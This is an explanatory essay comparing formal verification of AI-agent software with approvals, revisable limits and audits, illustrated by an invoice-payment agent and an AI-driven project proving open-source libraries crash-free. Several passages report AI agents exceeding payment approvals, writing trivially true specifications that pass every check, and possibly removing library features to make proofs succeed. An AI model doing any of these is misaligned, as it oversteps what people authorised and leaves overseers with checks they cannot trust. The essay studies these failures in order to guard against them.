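# Layered authorisation and external review as alternatives to verified correctness in AI safety

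## Proof and permission as grounds for letting an AI system act

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that uses software tools to take actions such as sending email, changing records or moving money. Anyone who deploys one needs grounds for letting it act. One possible ground is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets its specification in every case the mathematical model covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Anyone who lets a system act because it has been formally verified is relying on verified correctness. The other approach does not require a proof and instead relies on permissions, human approvals, limits that people can revise, and inspection by outsiders. Its core is layered authorisation, which requires several separate checks before an action, and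 more of them as the possible harm grows.

Paying a company's invoices is a convenient case for comparing proof and permission, and companies have already begun to use agents for it. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* that BILL, Visa and Billtrust had launched a live pilot in which agents pay approved invoices through suppliers' own websites.

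*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may approve what, gives the example of a company called Acme whose agent prepares supplier payments. A $3,800 payment to an existing supplier goes through on the agent's standing authority. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier exceeds what the agent may pay alone, so Acme's rules require evidence about the payee and the destination account, approval from an employee named Jane, and a second approver because the payment is above $25,000.

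### What a proof could establish about the payment

Suppose Acme wants certainty about the second signature. The specification might be that, for every sequence of requests the agent could issue, at least two different authorised people have approved each payment over $25,000 that the software releases in response. A tester tries only some of these sequences, while a proof covers all of them, including the ones nobody thought of.

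*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that the software around a language model prevents forbidden effects, even though the model's requests are unpredictable, because the proof assumes nothing about the model. It treats the AI as a procedure with unspecified contents that may return any action on the list the software accepts. The proof then concerns only the software. It starts from an abstract version that obeys the policy whatever action arrives. It then shows that the real program's starting state matches the abstract one, that each step of the real program matches some abstract step, and that safety carries over from the abstract step to the real one. By induction, no sequence of actions of any length can produce a forbidden effect.

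Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that the framework reads files only inside a permitted folder, calls only listed tools and stops after a set number of steps. They list irreversible financial actions among the harms the method is suited to preventing, though they did not verify a payment system. The two-signature rule has a suitable form for this method because it depends only on an amount and a record of approvals.

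The two-signature proof does not show that the invoice is genuine. The software receives only a document, which cannot establish that the goods arrived or that the supplier sent it. To include those facts in a proof, Acme would need a world model (a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings) that covered deliveries, suppliers and fraud. The two-signature proof needs only a small world model containing accounts, amounts and approvals. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) lists a fully specified environment and a provable world model among the conditions for formal verification. Engineers routinely formalise the relevant conditions for something like a fuel injector pump, but nobody has done so for commerce.

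Even the narrow proof depends on a trusted base, meaning everything that is assumed without proof. Moon and Varshney's trusted base includes the policy, the Dafny checker and compiler, and the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified software. If Acme's agent also has the password to the bank's website, it can transfer money there without using the verified software, even though the proof remains valid.

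Trusted bases also tend to be larger than the word "proved" suggests. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents built verified programs to check the answers of other, untrusted programs. The project's trusted base still included several compilers, the core of a proof assistant, and the parsers that read the input. No human had read the parsers' code.

### How permissions, an approver and an auditor would treat it

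Authorisation is a decision, by a person or an enforced rule, that a given actor may take a given action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish it from authentication, which only establishes who is asking. Acme's agent can log in with a valid credential and still have no authority to pay $50,000. On their account, the language model proposes an action and the surrounding system decides whether to allow it, and legitimate authority always traces back to a human. The decision takes effect at an enforcement point, the place outside the model where an action is allowed or blocked. For Acme, that would be the payment service that holds the bank credentials.

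Instructing an agent to wait for approval is a poor substitute for a system that blocks unapproved actions. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) ran four current models through simulated banking work in which some payments needed approval through a review queue. On nine tasks that he audited for approval violations, Gemini 4 Argon broke the rule in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it executed the action, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. Some violations were minor, such as five payments by Sol that were $20.47 below the approved sum. Others were more serious. In one run, Gemini read a revised request as still pending and transferred $51,800 with only $43,650 authorised, a transfer that a payment service would have refused if it had checked the approval record.

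Each check is a layer, and Acme could use several. The outermost might govern which tools the agent can use and when. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether groups of agents stay within their permissions, includes such a policy for supplier payments. The agent may look up purchase orders and delivery records and draft a batch of payments straight away, but it may issue the payments only after the user approves the batch, and it may never open tools unrelated to the task. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) adds a less obvious but important restriction, which is that its invoice agent cannot change supplier records. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) explains the concern behind such rules, which is that an agent able to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments combines in one identity jobs that companies spent decades keeping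 separate.

The $25,000 threshold is a reviewable limit, meaning a bound on what a system may do that named people can inspect, tighten, loosen or revoke. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, insists that accountable humans set such limits in advance and that the agent never sets its own. Approving an exception should not change the limit. In *Provable Authority*, for example, Jane's signature on the $50,000 payment authorises only that payment. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a companion proposal, ties each approval to a digest, a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact transaction. The system releases nothing until both approvals carry the same digest, so nobody can reuse a signature for a small payment to approve a large one.

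Jane can also check facts that no proof about the payment software covers, by telephoning the supplier or asking the warehouse whether anything arrived. Whether she does is an empirical question. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, contrasts ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence. Review becomes more ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the AI's output reads fluently. Dykstra calls a reviewer in that position a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame without being able to judge the decision.

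An outside auditor would probably see the payment months later. In external review, people who do not answer to a system's developer examine the system or its safety argument. The auditor might trace a sample of payments back to purchase orders and deliveries, ask why the threshold is $25,000 and not $10,000, and count how often the approvers have refused. Manheim and Homewood would call Jane's approval "control", because it can stop the payment, and the later audit "oversight", because it detects failures and shapes what happens next. The distinction is not absolute, since banks sometimes catch a fraud in time to reverse it.

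Auditors can also examine the agent's safety case before the agent starts work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Acme might argue that the agent is safe enough to pay existing suppliers, citing the proof of the two-signature rule, the approvers' record of refusals, and tests showing that the agent has no other route to the bank. A proof can therefore be one piece of evidence in an argument that also relies on people.

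### Three separate questions

Much confusion about proof and permission comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether a system does what its specification requires, whether the specification is right, and who has the authority to let the system act.

Formal verification is the best available way to establish whether a system meets its specification, within the limits of the trusted base. Permission systems need this assurance too, because an approval rule is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. Acme could use a proof to check that code.

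A proof does not show that the specification is right. Suppose the agent splits a $40,000 invoice into two payments of $20,000. Neither payment exceeds $25,000, so neither needs a second signature, and the proof still holds. Moon and Varshney found a subtler case in their own work, where language models wrote the specifications. In one configuration, the specification left blank the field that the safety condition was supposed to govern, so the condition held trivially, and every automated quality check passed. The equivalent for Acme would be a proof that every recorded payment has two signatures when the software never records a payment.

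People who know the business are the most likely to notice when a specification fails to capture what its writers meant. An approver might notice two odd payments on one day, for example, or an auditor might ask what a rule was for. They can also miss such errors, and no procedure certifies that a specification is free of them. A reviewable limit lets people correct the mistake once someone has found it.

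Only authorisation can establish whether an AI system was allowed to act. Flawless software can still pay an invoice that nobody asked it to pay. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's output may be plausible and still unauthorised. Authorisation does not establish correctness either, since a person's right to approve a payment does not make the invoice genuine.

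### Guarantees and reductions of risk

Moon and Varshney rank safety claims by the situations they cover. An empirical claim covers the cases someone tested, a distributional claim covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal claim covers every action the software can accept. Grok's clean record in *Bank-World* supports an empirical claim. Even if the 67 attempts were independent, having no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of around 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The two-signature proof supports a universal claim, though only over the modelled cases.

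A human approver makes harm less likely. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices are forged and the approver catches 18, so Acme pays only two of them. That reduction is worth having, and it concerns forgery, which the proof did not cover. A limit instead reduces the size of the harm. *Provable Compliance* describes an agent that may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. However many invoices are forged, the agent acting alone can lose at most $25,000 in a month. If someone has also verified the code that enforces the cap, Acme has a guarantee about its worst loss without knowing which invoices are real. This seems to be the most useful thing a proof can do in a setting like Acme's, where no available world model covers the facts that matter most.

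Trained neural networks make the choice between proof and permission pressing. In ordinary payment software, a programmer writes the line that compares an amount with a limit, and another programmer can read it or prove something about it. Developers of a language model instead write a training procedure, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the outputs look right, so the model contains no written rule such as "wait for approval" to inspect. Dykstra describes this as a change from software whose logic people can trace to a statistical system whose behaviour they must characterise. In Rupawalla's results, Gemini transferred $51,800 too early in one attempt at a task, but in another it waited for approval before sending the same amount. A company that wants to use such an agent now can prove things about the software around it, rely on permissions and review, or do both.

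### How much authorisation an action needs

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that actions with greater potential consequences should require stronger authorisation, with checks that share fewer weaknesses. Acme's rules follow the first half of this principle, requiring no human approval for $3,800 and two approvals for $50,000. The second half is easier to neglect. If Jane and her colleague both rely on a summary that the agent wrote, one false statement in it can mislead them both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at once. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore give little weight to the number of checks alone. A better second check would use evidence the agent did not produce, such as the warehouse's delivery record.

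They present the principle as qualitative, on the condition that it allows for urgency and for the harm that delay can do. The sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sends every payment to human review, because payments are irreversible. It forbids any payment that originates in retrieved content, such as an email, because it cannot detect whether someone planted the instruction there. Reviewing every payment creates queues, and a queue of routine $3,800 invoices can overload reviewers, a problem *LAAF* warns about. Strict rules for small payments may therefore weaken the scrutiny of large ones.

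Layered authorisation and external review can be an "alternative" to verified correctness in two senses. They can replace it, which is the realistic reading when the question is whether an invoice is genuine, since nobody has a proof to offer. They can also be a stopgap. Manheim and Homewood treat today's limits, which engineers devise separately for each application, as what is available until researchers can build reliable world models that support provable claims, the aim of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. On that reading, Acme would retire some of its approvals as the proofs improved.

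"Alternative" can also mean a complement, which is how Moon and Varshney see their own method. They recommend combining it with isolation of the agent's process, training aimed at honest behaviour, and adversarial testing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, similarly argues that formal verification cannot remove every risk but can secure substantial parts of the systems around AI agents, and that code-writing AI may make verification cheap enough to use widely. For Acme, that would mean proving the correctness of the few hundred lines of code that count signatures and enforce the monthly cap, and having a person check by phone that the supplier exists.

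## Proving software correct: Claude and 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Theorem, a formal-methods company, tested how far AI has made it easier to prove software correct. Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs call for tasks such as reading file formats and compressing data. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives as the motive that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so developers need a way to prove that code has none.

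The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's Russian account, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

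### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. A library runs only when another program calls it, so each project supplies fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that take a string of bytes, pass it to some of the library's functions and exit. The 239 "entry points" in the Anthropic and Theorem project are the starting functions of 239 such harnesses.

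*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes how the project's pipeline, OSS-Verify, turns a harness into a theorem. The pipeline first compiles the library and the harness into one executable. For C and C++ code, it adds sanitizers, which are checks that crash the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something the language leaves undefined. Many such errors would otherwise corrupt data silently. With sanitizers, "this program has no memory errors" comes close to meaning "this program never crashes", which is much easier to state formally.

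The pipeline then combines the executable with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem automatically. The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, and every response and memory layout the Linux model allows, the program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that a programmer wrote into the code. Some harnesses compress their input, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original, so proving that these harnesses never fail also proves that compression loses no data.

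Testing could never establish this, since the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The 64 MB limit is a setting that anyone can raise by regenerating the theorem and proving it again.

Claude writes each proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. Rocq's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts or rejects every step, so nobody has to read or trust Claude's reasoning. Claude also does not choose what to prove, because the theorem comes mechanically from a harness that the library's developers already use. That removes an opportunity for the kind of failure Moon and Varshney found, where a model wrote a specification that held trivially.

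### Why the proofs concern machine code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into processor instructions. A proof about source code needs a formal account of the programming language, and it protects users only if the compiler translates the code correctly. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, supports working on the compiled file instead by pointing out that compilers have many bugs. Working on the compiled file also allows one model of the processor to be used for programs in every language.

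Anthropic and Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V, an openly published processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set. Most desktop and server computers use x86, the Intel and AMD design, which is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates the difference with strcmp, which compares two pieces of text. In the simple C library used for the RISC-V proofs, strcmp takes 14 instructions with 4 jumps. In the version that glibc, the usual Linux C library, selected for Leip's x86 processor, it takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps, and glibc runs it before the user's program starts.

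The proof was done on a compiled file, so it applies to that file alone. Compiling the same source for a laptop produces a different file, which the theorem does not cover. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledged this limit in a passage Leip quotes: "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". The RISC-V proof is still good evidence about the source code, because most programming mistakes would survive compilation for any of these processors. But this is the kind of evidence that testing provides, and the universal guarantee covers only the RISC-V file.

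### How a stuck proof exposes a bug

Lim and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an invented example. A library lets a program open a stream of data, read pieces of it and close it. The read function should never return more bytes than remain in the stream, but it mistakenly compares the request with the stream's total length.

Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes, and a program reads 40 of them and then asks for 40 more. To prove the second read safe, a prover must show that the current position plus the length of the read does not exceed the total, or 40 + 40 ≤ 64. This is false, so no proof exists. The step that cannot be proved identifies the fault, which is that the read runs 16 bytes past the end of the data.

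A prover can also get stuck because it has not found the right argument, so the agent has to work out which problem it has. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library. The pipeline then compiled the patched version and generated a new theorem, which Claude had to prove.

Under this procedure, an agent could finish a proof by removing functionality from the library. A file reader that rejects every file never crashes, so the no-crash theorem would still hold. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch. Even in this proof project, part of the assurance came from reviewing patches for problems that the proof could not rule out.

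The process uncovered hundreds of bugs. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, in which certain inputs made the library write beyond the memory set aside for them. Lim and colleagues note that some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Where Claude changed a library, the proof applies to the changed version, so people who run the old version still have the old bugs. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing proofs for libraries that needed no changes and specifications that Claude could not prove, among other things.

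Two smaller efforts proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. Claude also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The project then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. These tests were necessary because the proof could show only that the new interpreter matched a formal description of Python, not that the description matched Python as people use it.

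### What the proofs do not cover

The boundaries of the no-crash guarantee are precise, and most of them matter to anyone who uses one of these libraries.

| | Inside the theorem | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Anything smaller than 64 MB | Anything larger |
| Use of the library | The calls one harness makes, in its order | Other functions, other orders, other settings |
| Property | Normal exit, no memory error, no failed assertion | Wrong answers that no assertion checks |
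| Program | One self-contained file with a single thread | Several threads, or libraries that load at run time |
| Machine | Modelled RISC-V and Linux, with a fixed memory budget | x86, Arm, and hardware that misbehaves |

According to Lim and colleagues, the trusted base has three parts. The harness and the theorem must express what people mean by "correct". The models of RISC-V and Linux must match real machines. The Rocq kernel must be sound, as must the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on.

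Trusted bases do contain errors. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents proved properties of xv6, a small operating-system kernel, and of a program running on it. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in Sail's model of the RISC-V processor, on which the proof relied. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) recounts a fuzzing campaign against a program verified in Lean, another proof assistant. The campaign found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million executions, but it did find two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered.

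The most serious limitation is probably that the proof covers only the calls the harness makes. In Lim and colleagues' example, which uses an invented library, the developers' harness opens the stream, reads from it once and closes it. A single read from the start of the stream is always safe, so OSS-Verify can prove that the harness never crashes. But any ordinary program that reads twice can still trigger the bug. The example shows that a library can have a serious flaw despite a correct proof, but not how often this happens among the 123 real libraries.

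As a remedy, Lim and colleagues propose verification harnesses, which interpret the input bytes as a list of calls to make. Since the theorem covers every input, it then covers every sequence of calls. But a program that reads from a stream it has already closed may crash through no fault of the library, so the harness has to exclude illegal sequences while keeping all the legal ones. Lim and colleagues use AI agents to extract the rules for legal sequences from each library's code and documentation, and they write the rules about order in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before what. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. These are harder to prove because the prover has to reason about arbitrarily long sequences of calls and about data that persists between them.

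The limitation to RISC-V already looks temporary. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip presented a proof covering a run of an x86 program with glibc from launch to exit. It assumes a particular model of processor and allows the program to crash during start-up. On 10 November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went further on Arm, the design used in most phones. Their agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of libsignal, the software that implements the Signal messaging app's encryption. These include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.

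### The old case against program proofs

The project bears on a dispute that dates from 1979, when Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, simplify it, teach it and use the result elsewhere, and find errors along the way. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They added that programs change constantly, that each change would require a new proof, and that specifications of real software are large and untidy, with no formal way to check them against what people want. They imagined a programmer who receives the single word "VERIFIED" from a machine, and asked what the programmer would then know about whether the program was dependable.

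In his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program proof, argued that engineers had relied on design reviews, extensive testing, constant correction of errors and generous safety margins in the code, and had absorbed some ideas from research on proof into their ordinary habits. OSS-Verify draws on one of these practices, since its theorems come from tests that developers wrote for other reasons.

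The strongest early counterexample to the 1979 paper was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to the machine. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) puts seL4 at about 8,700 lines of C. The kernel took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. According to the seL4 project's website, the original 2009 proof showed that the C code matched its specification. Later proofs showed that the compiled kernel matches it too, so users need not trust the compiler, and that the specification enforces security properties such as confidentiality. The confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes, so engineers have to deal with those by measurement.

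DARPA, the US defence research agency, then tested such software under attack. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012, put seL4 and other verified components into small drones and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional attackers started with control of a non-critical part of the helicopter's software but could not reach the flight controls. Much of the remaining software was unverified, but the verified kernel confined it.

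Automated, machine-checked proof has answered several of the 1979 objections. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read proofs about programs, and nobody will read 180 million lines of Rocq, but this no longer matters much because Rocq's kernel checks every step. The objection about change has weakened too, since OSS-Verify generates and proves a new theorem after each patch. The objection about labour has also weakened, since OSS-Verify's agents produced 1.6 million lines of proof for the xv6 kernel, which is about three-quarters the size of seL4. OSS-Verify took a few weeks, compared with twenty person-years for seL4's proof, but most of its proofs show only that a program does not crash, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires.

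The third objection, about specifications, has become stronger. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new enthusiasm for verification mainly to AI coding. Agents write programs that people do not fully understand, so people need some other assurance, and agents also make proofs easier to produce. If the same agents write the specifications, people do not fully understand the theorem being proved either.

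### Specifications as the new bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software for clients. They argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the difficulty has shifted to specification and modelling, and they divide this difficulty into two gaps.

One gap lies between the code and its mathematical model. A language model that describes a program in a formal language may leave something out, and the proofs will still succeed. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies on several computers in agreement, it returned more or less the textbook version of the agreement protocol. This formal model passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on conformance to the real code. OSS-Verify largely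 avoids this problem because it works from the program's machine code, not from an AI's description of it.

The other gap lies between the specification and what people want. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which an AI system had to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study they cite, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The computer accepted 89.5 per cent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 per cent meant the same as the original. Using a second AI to check is a partial remedy at best. When researchers had language models judge AI-written specifications for code, the models missed a quarter of the failures.

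Keles also argues that when people called seL4 a verified kernel, they could assume the theorem was worth proving, because specialists had reviewed it, other projects had built on it and its researchers' reputations depended on it. But Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than specialists can scrutinise. This is close to the 1979 argument, but applied to definitions instead of proofs. A machine can check a proof without any social process, but people still have to agree that the theorem is the right one. Keles would abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people state which properties of which program they have verified. Under that rule, Anthropic and Theorem would say they verified the absence of crashes in 239 test programs.

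The best reply is that specifications are much smaller than what they govern, so when proofs are easy to produce, people can focus their attention where it is useful. The Signal project's 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, a ratio of 250 to one. People guide the agent that writes the specifications, while the agents that write proofs work alone. The system accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification, so these agents cannot make their task easier by weakening the theorem. But 26,000 lines is a lot to review carefully, at three times the length of seL4's source code. Leip answers that, in this kind of project, the work on some of the material, such as the proof checker and the model of the processor, is done once and many later proofs can reuse it.

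GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, applies the same reasoning to everyday programming. A team spends longer agreeing on what the software should do, then signs off on it. An agent writes the code and a proof that the code meets the agreed intent, and nobody reads every line. A careful team would have to review intent anyway, which weakens the complaint that formal specifications add a burden.

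This reply is convincing when the intent is already clear, as with "never crash", a published file format or an encryption protocol that cryptographers have studied for years, but much weaker when nobody has settled what correct behaviour would be. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. Most of what people ask AI agents to do is closer to designing a user interface than to building a database.

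### The library and the AI that uses it

Claude can be careless or even dishonest when writing a proof without doing much damage, because the Rocq kernel rejects invalid steps. Nothing comparable checks the choices Claude or any other model makes as an agent using a proved library. Suppose Acme's payment agent reads XML invoices with a verified version of libexpat. A malicious file under 64 MB could not crash the verified test program, which is useful because attackers often use such crashes to take over a computer. But the agent could still read a well-formed forged invoice and propose to pay it.

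The theorem covers the library's machine code but not the neural network that decides what to do with the result. Proofs about networks, or about the physical effects of their actions, need different kinds of models. Verified code can also restrict an agent from outside, as the permission language Cedar does, but someone still has to decide what to permit.

Even the broader proofs that Lim and colleagues want would not change this. A verification harness covers every "well-behaved client", meaning any program that calls the library in a legal order with legal arguments. When an AI agent writes the calling code, the theorem assumes that this code is well-behaved. If the code closes a stream and then reads from it, the program may crash even though the library's proof is sound.

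## Proving an AI system's actions safe: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Proofs about a library do not limit what an AI agent decides to do with it. Some researchers want to address those decisions by proving properties of the neural network that makes them. Others instead try to prove that each action the network proposes is safe, given a mathematical description of its environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this second approach and gave the fullest statement of it.

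### Proofs about the network itself

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is a score for each label. Robustness is the property researchers have studied most. A robustness proof starts from one image, say of a stop sign, and a small number ε. It shows that "stop sign" keeps the highest score for every image in which each pixel's brightness differs from the original by at most ε.

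A prover can establish that small input changes won't change a network's answer by following ranges through the calculation instead of single values. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, a and b, computes h = max(0, a − b), and answers "stop" whenever h is above 0.1. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, h is 0.4, so the answer is "stop". If each input may change by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then a − b is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so h stays above 0.1 and the answer is still "stop".

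Working with ranges loses information, though. Subtracting a number a from itself gives 0, but if the prover has only the range 0.5 to 0.7 for a, the subtraction gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, this extra width builds up from layer to layer until the final ranges are too wide to prove anything. The prover can then split the problem into cases, according to whether each "max" unit passes its input on or returns zero. A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ cases.

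The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes, and engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. Each network has 300 "max" units, which give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

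In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote a solver called Reluplex, which splits a unit into cases only when it has to. They proved that most of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. When they tried to prove a different property, they found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice.

Even a complete set of such proofs would not show that two aircraft never collide, because a collision also depends on how the aircraft move after the system gives its advice. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that a proof without a world model can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, not to what happens as a result.

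Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. By 2022 the field's annual competition included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), although the task was to prove robustness to very small changes in the image. Language models are much larger. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what formal tools can usefully verify. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, added that computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs.

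Some advocates of formal methods agree. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls proofs about the learned component a "nonstarter". It cites work on toy versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, in which the computation needed for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. *Position*, a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, disagrees, arguing that formal methods can both prove safety properties of trained models and steer training towards them. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) announced a keynote on certifying that frontier models write secure code and avoid catastrophic conversations. The abstract promises stronger guarantees than benchmarks or adversarial testing can give, which is a lower standard than a guarantee covering every possible input.

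Specifying what to prove may be a greater difficulty than size. Researchers can state precisely that an image's label must stay the same when each pixel changes by ε, but nobody has an equally precise version of "the chatbot never gives harmful advice". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world outside the chatbot, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

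### What no verifier can do

A general-purpose safety checker is impossible for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do when they run. If some programs have a given property of that behaviour and others lack it, no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has the property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever pay out more than $25,000. If one could, we could also use it to find out whether any given program P finishes or runs for ever. We would write a new program that runs P with its payments switched off and then, if P finishes, pays out $30,000. The new program would pay out more than $25,000 exactly when P finishes, so checking it would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program.

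Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs and checkers that sometimes return "don't know". For example, no checker can decide for every program whether it crashes, but Claude proved that many particular programs do not crash.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit on verifying single decisions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity near one million. Hasan encodes one decision of an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output obeys the policy. The theorem applies to any formal system that proves only true statements and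 whose proofs a computer can list. Each such system has a threshold, and it cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" when n is above that threshold.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the formal system could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print the x in it. This program might need 10,000 bits for the search and a few dozen more to specify the number one million, yet it would print a string that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print.

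Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a certain complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving that a decision is both compliant and highly complex, because complexity cannot be proved beyond a threshold, as Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. If the policy is that the output must begin with a zero, a verifier can certify any compliant decision, however complex, by reading its first bit. About half of all possible decisions comply with this policy, which fits Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful.

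*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system. Hasan credits Vassilev's work as an inspiration. NIST (2026), the US standards agency where Vassilev works, concludes from it that developers cannot patch a language model once and expect it to stay secure, so they should keep searching for weaknesses until attacks take more resources than attackers have.

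None of these results prevents engineers from designing particular systems to be provable. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes developing software together with its proof, and building hardware that will not run code without one. Nobody then has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, since a program without a proof does not run. Hasan similarly recommends that each decision come with its own proof for a verifier to check.

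The drawback is that such a system will refuse some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), an impossibility theorem about gatekeeping AI agents, states this limit in its title. These refusals are tolerable if enough useful programs are still approved, but the impossibility theorems do not show whether that is the case.

### World model, specification and verifier

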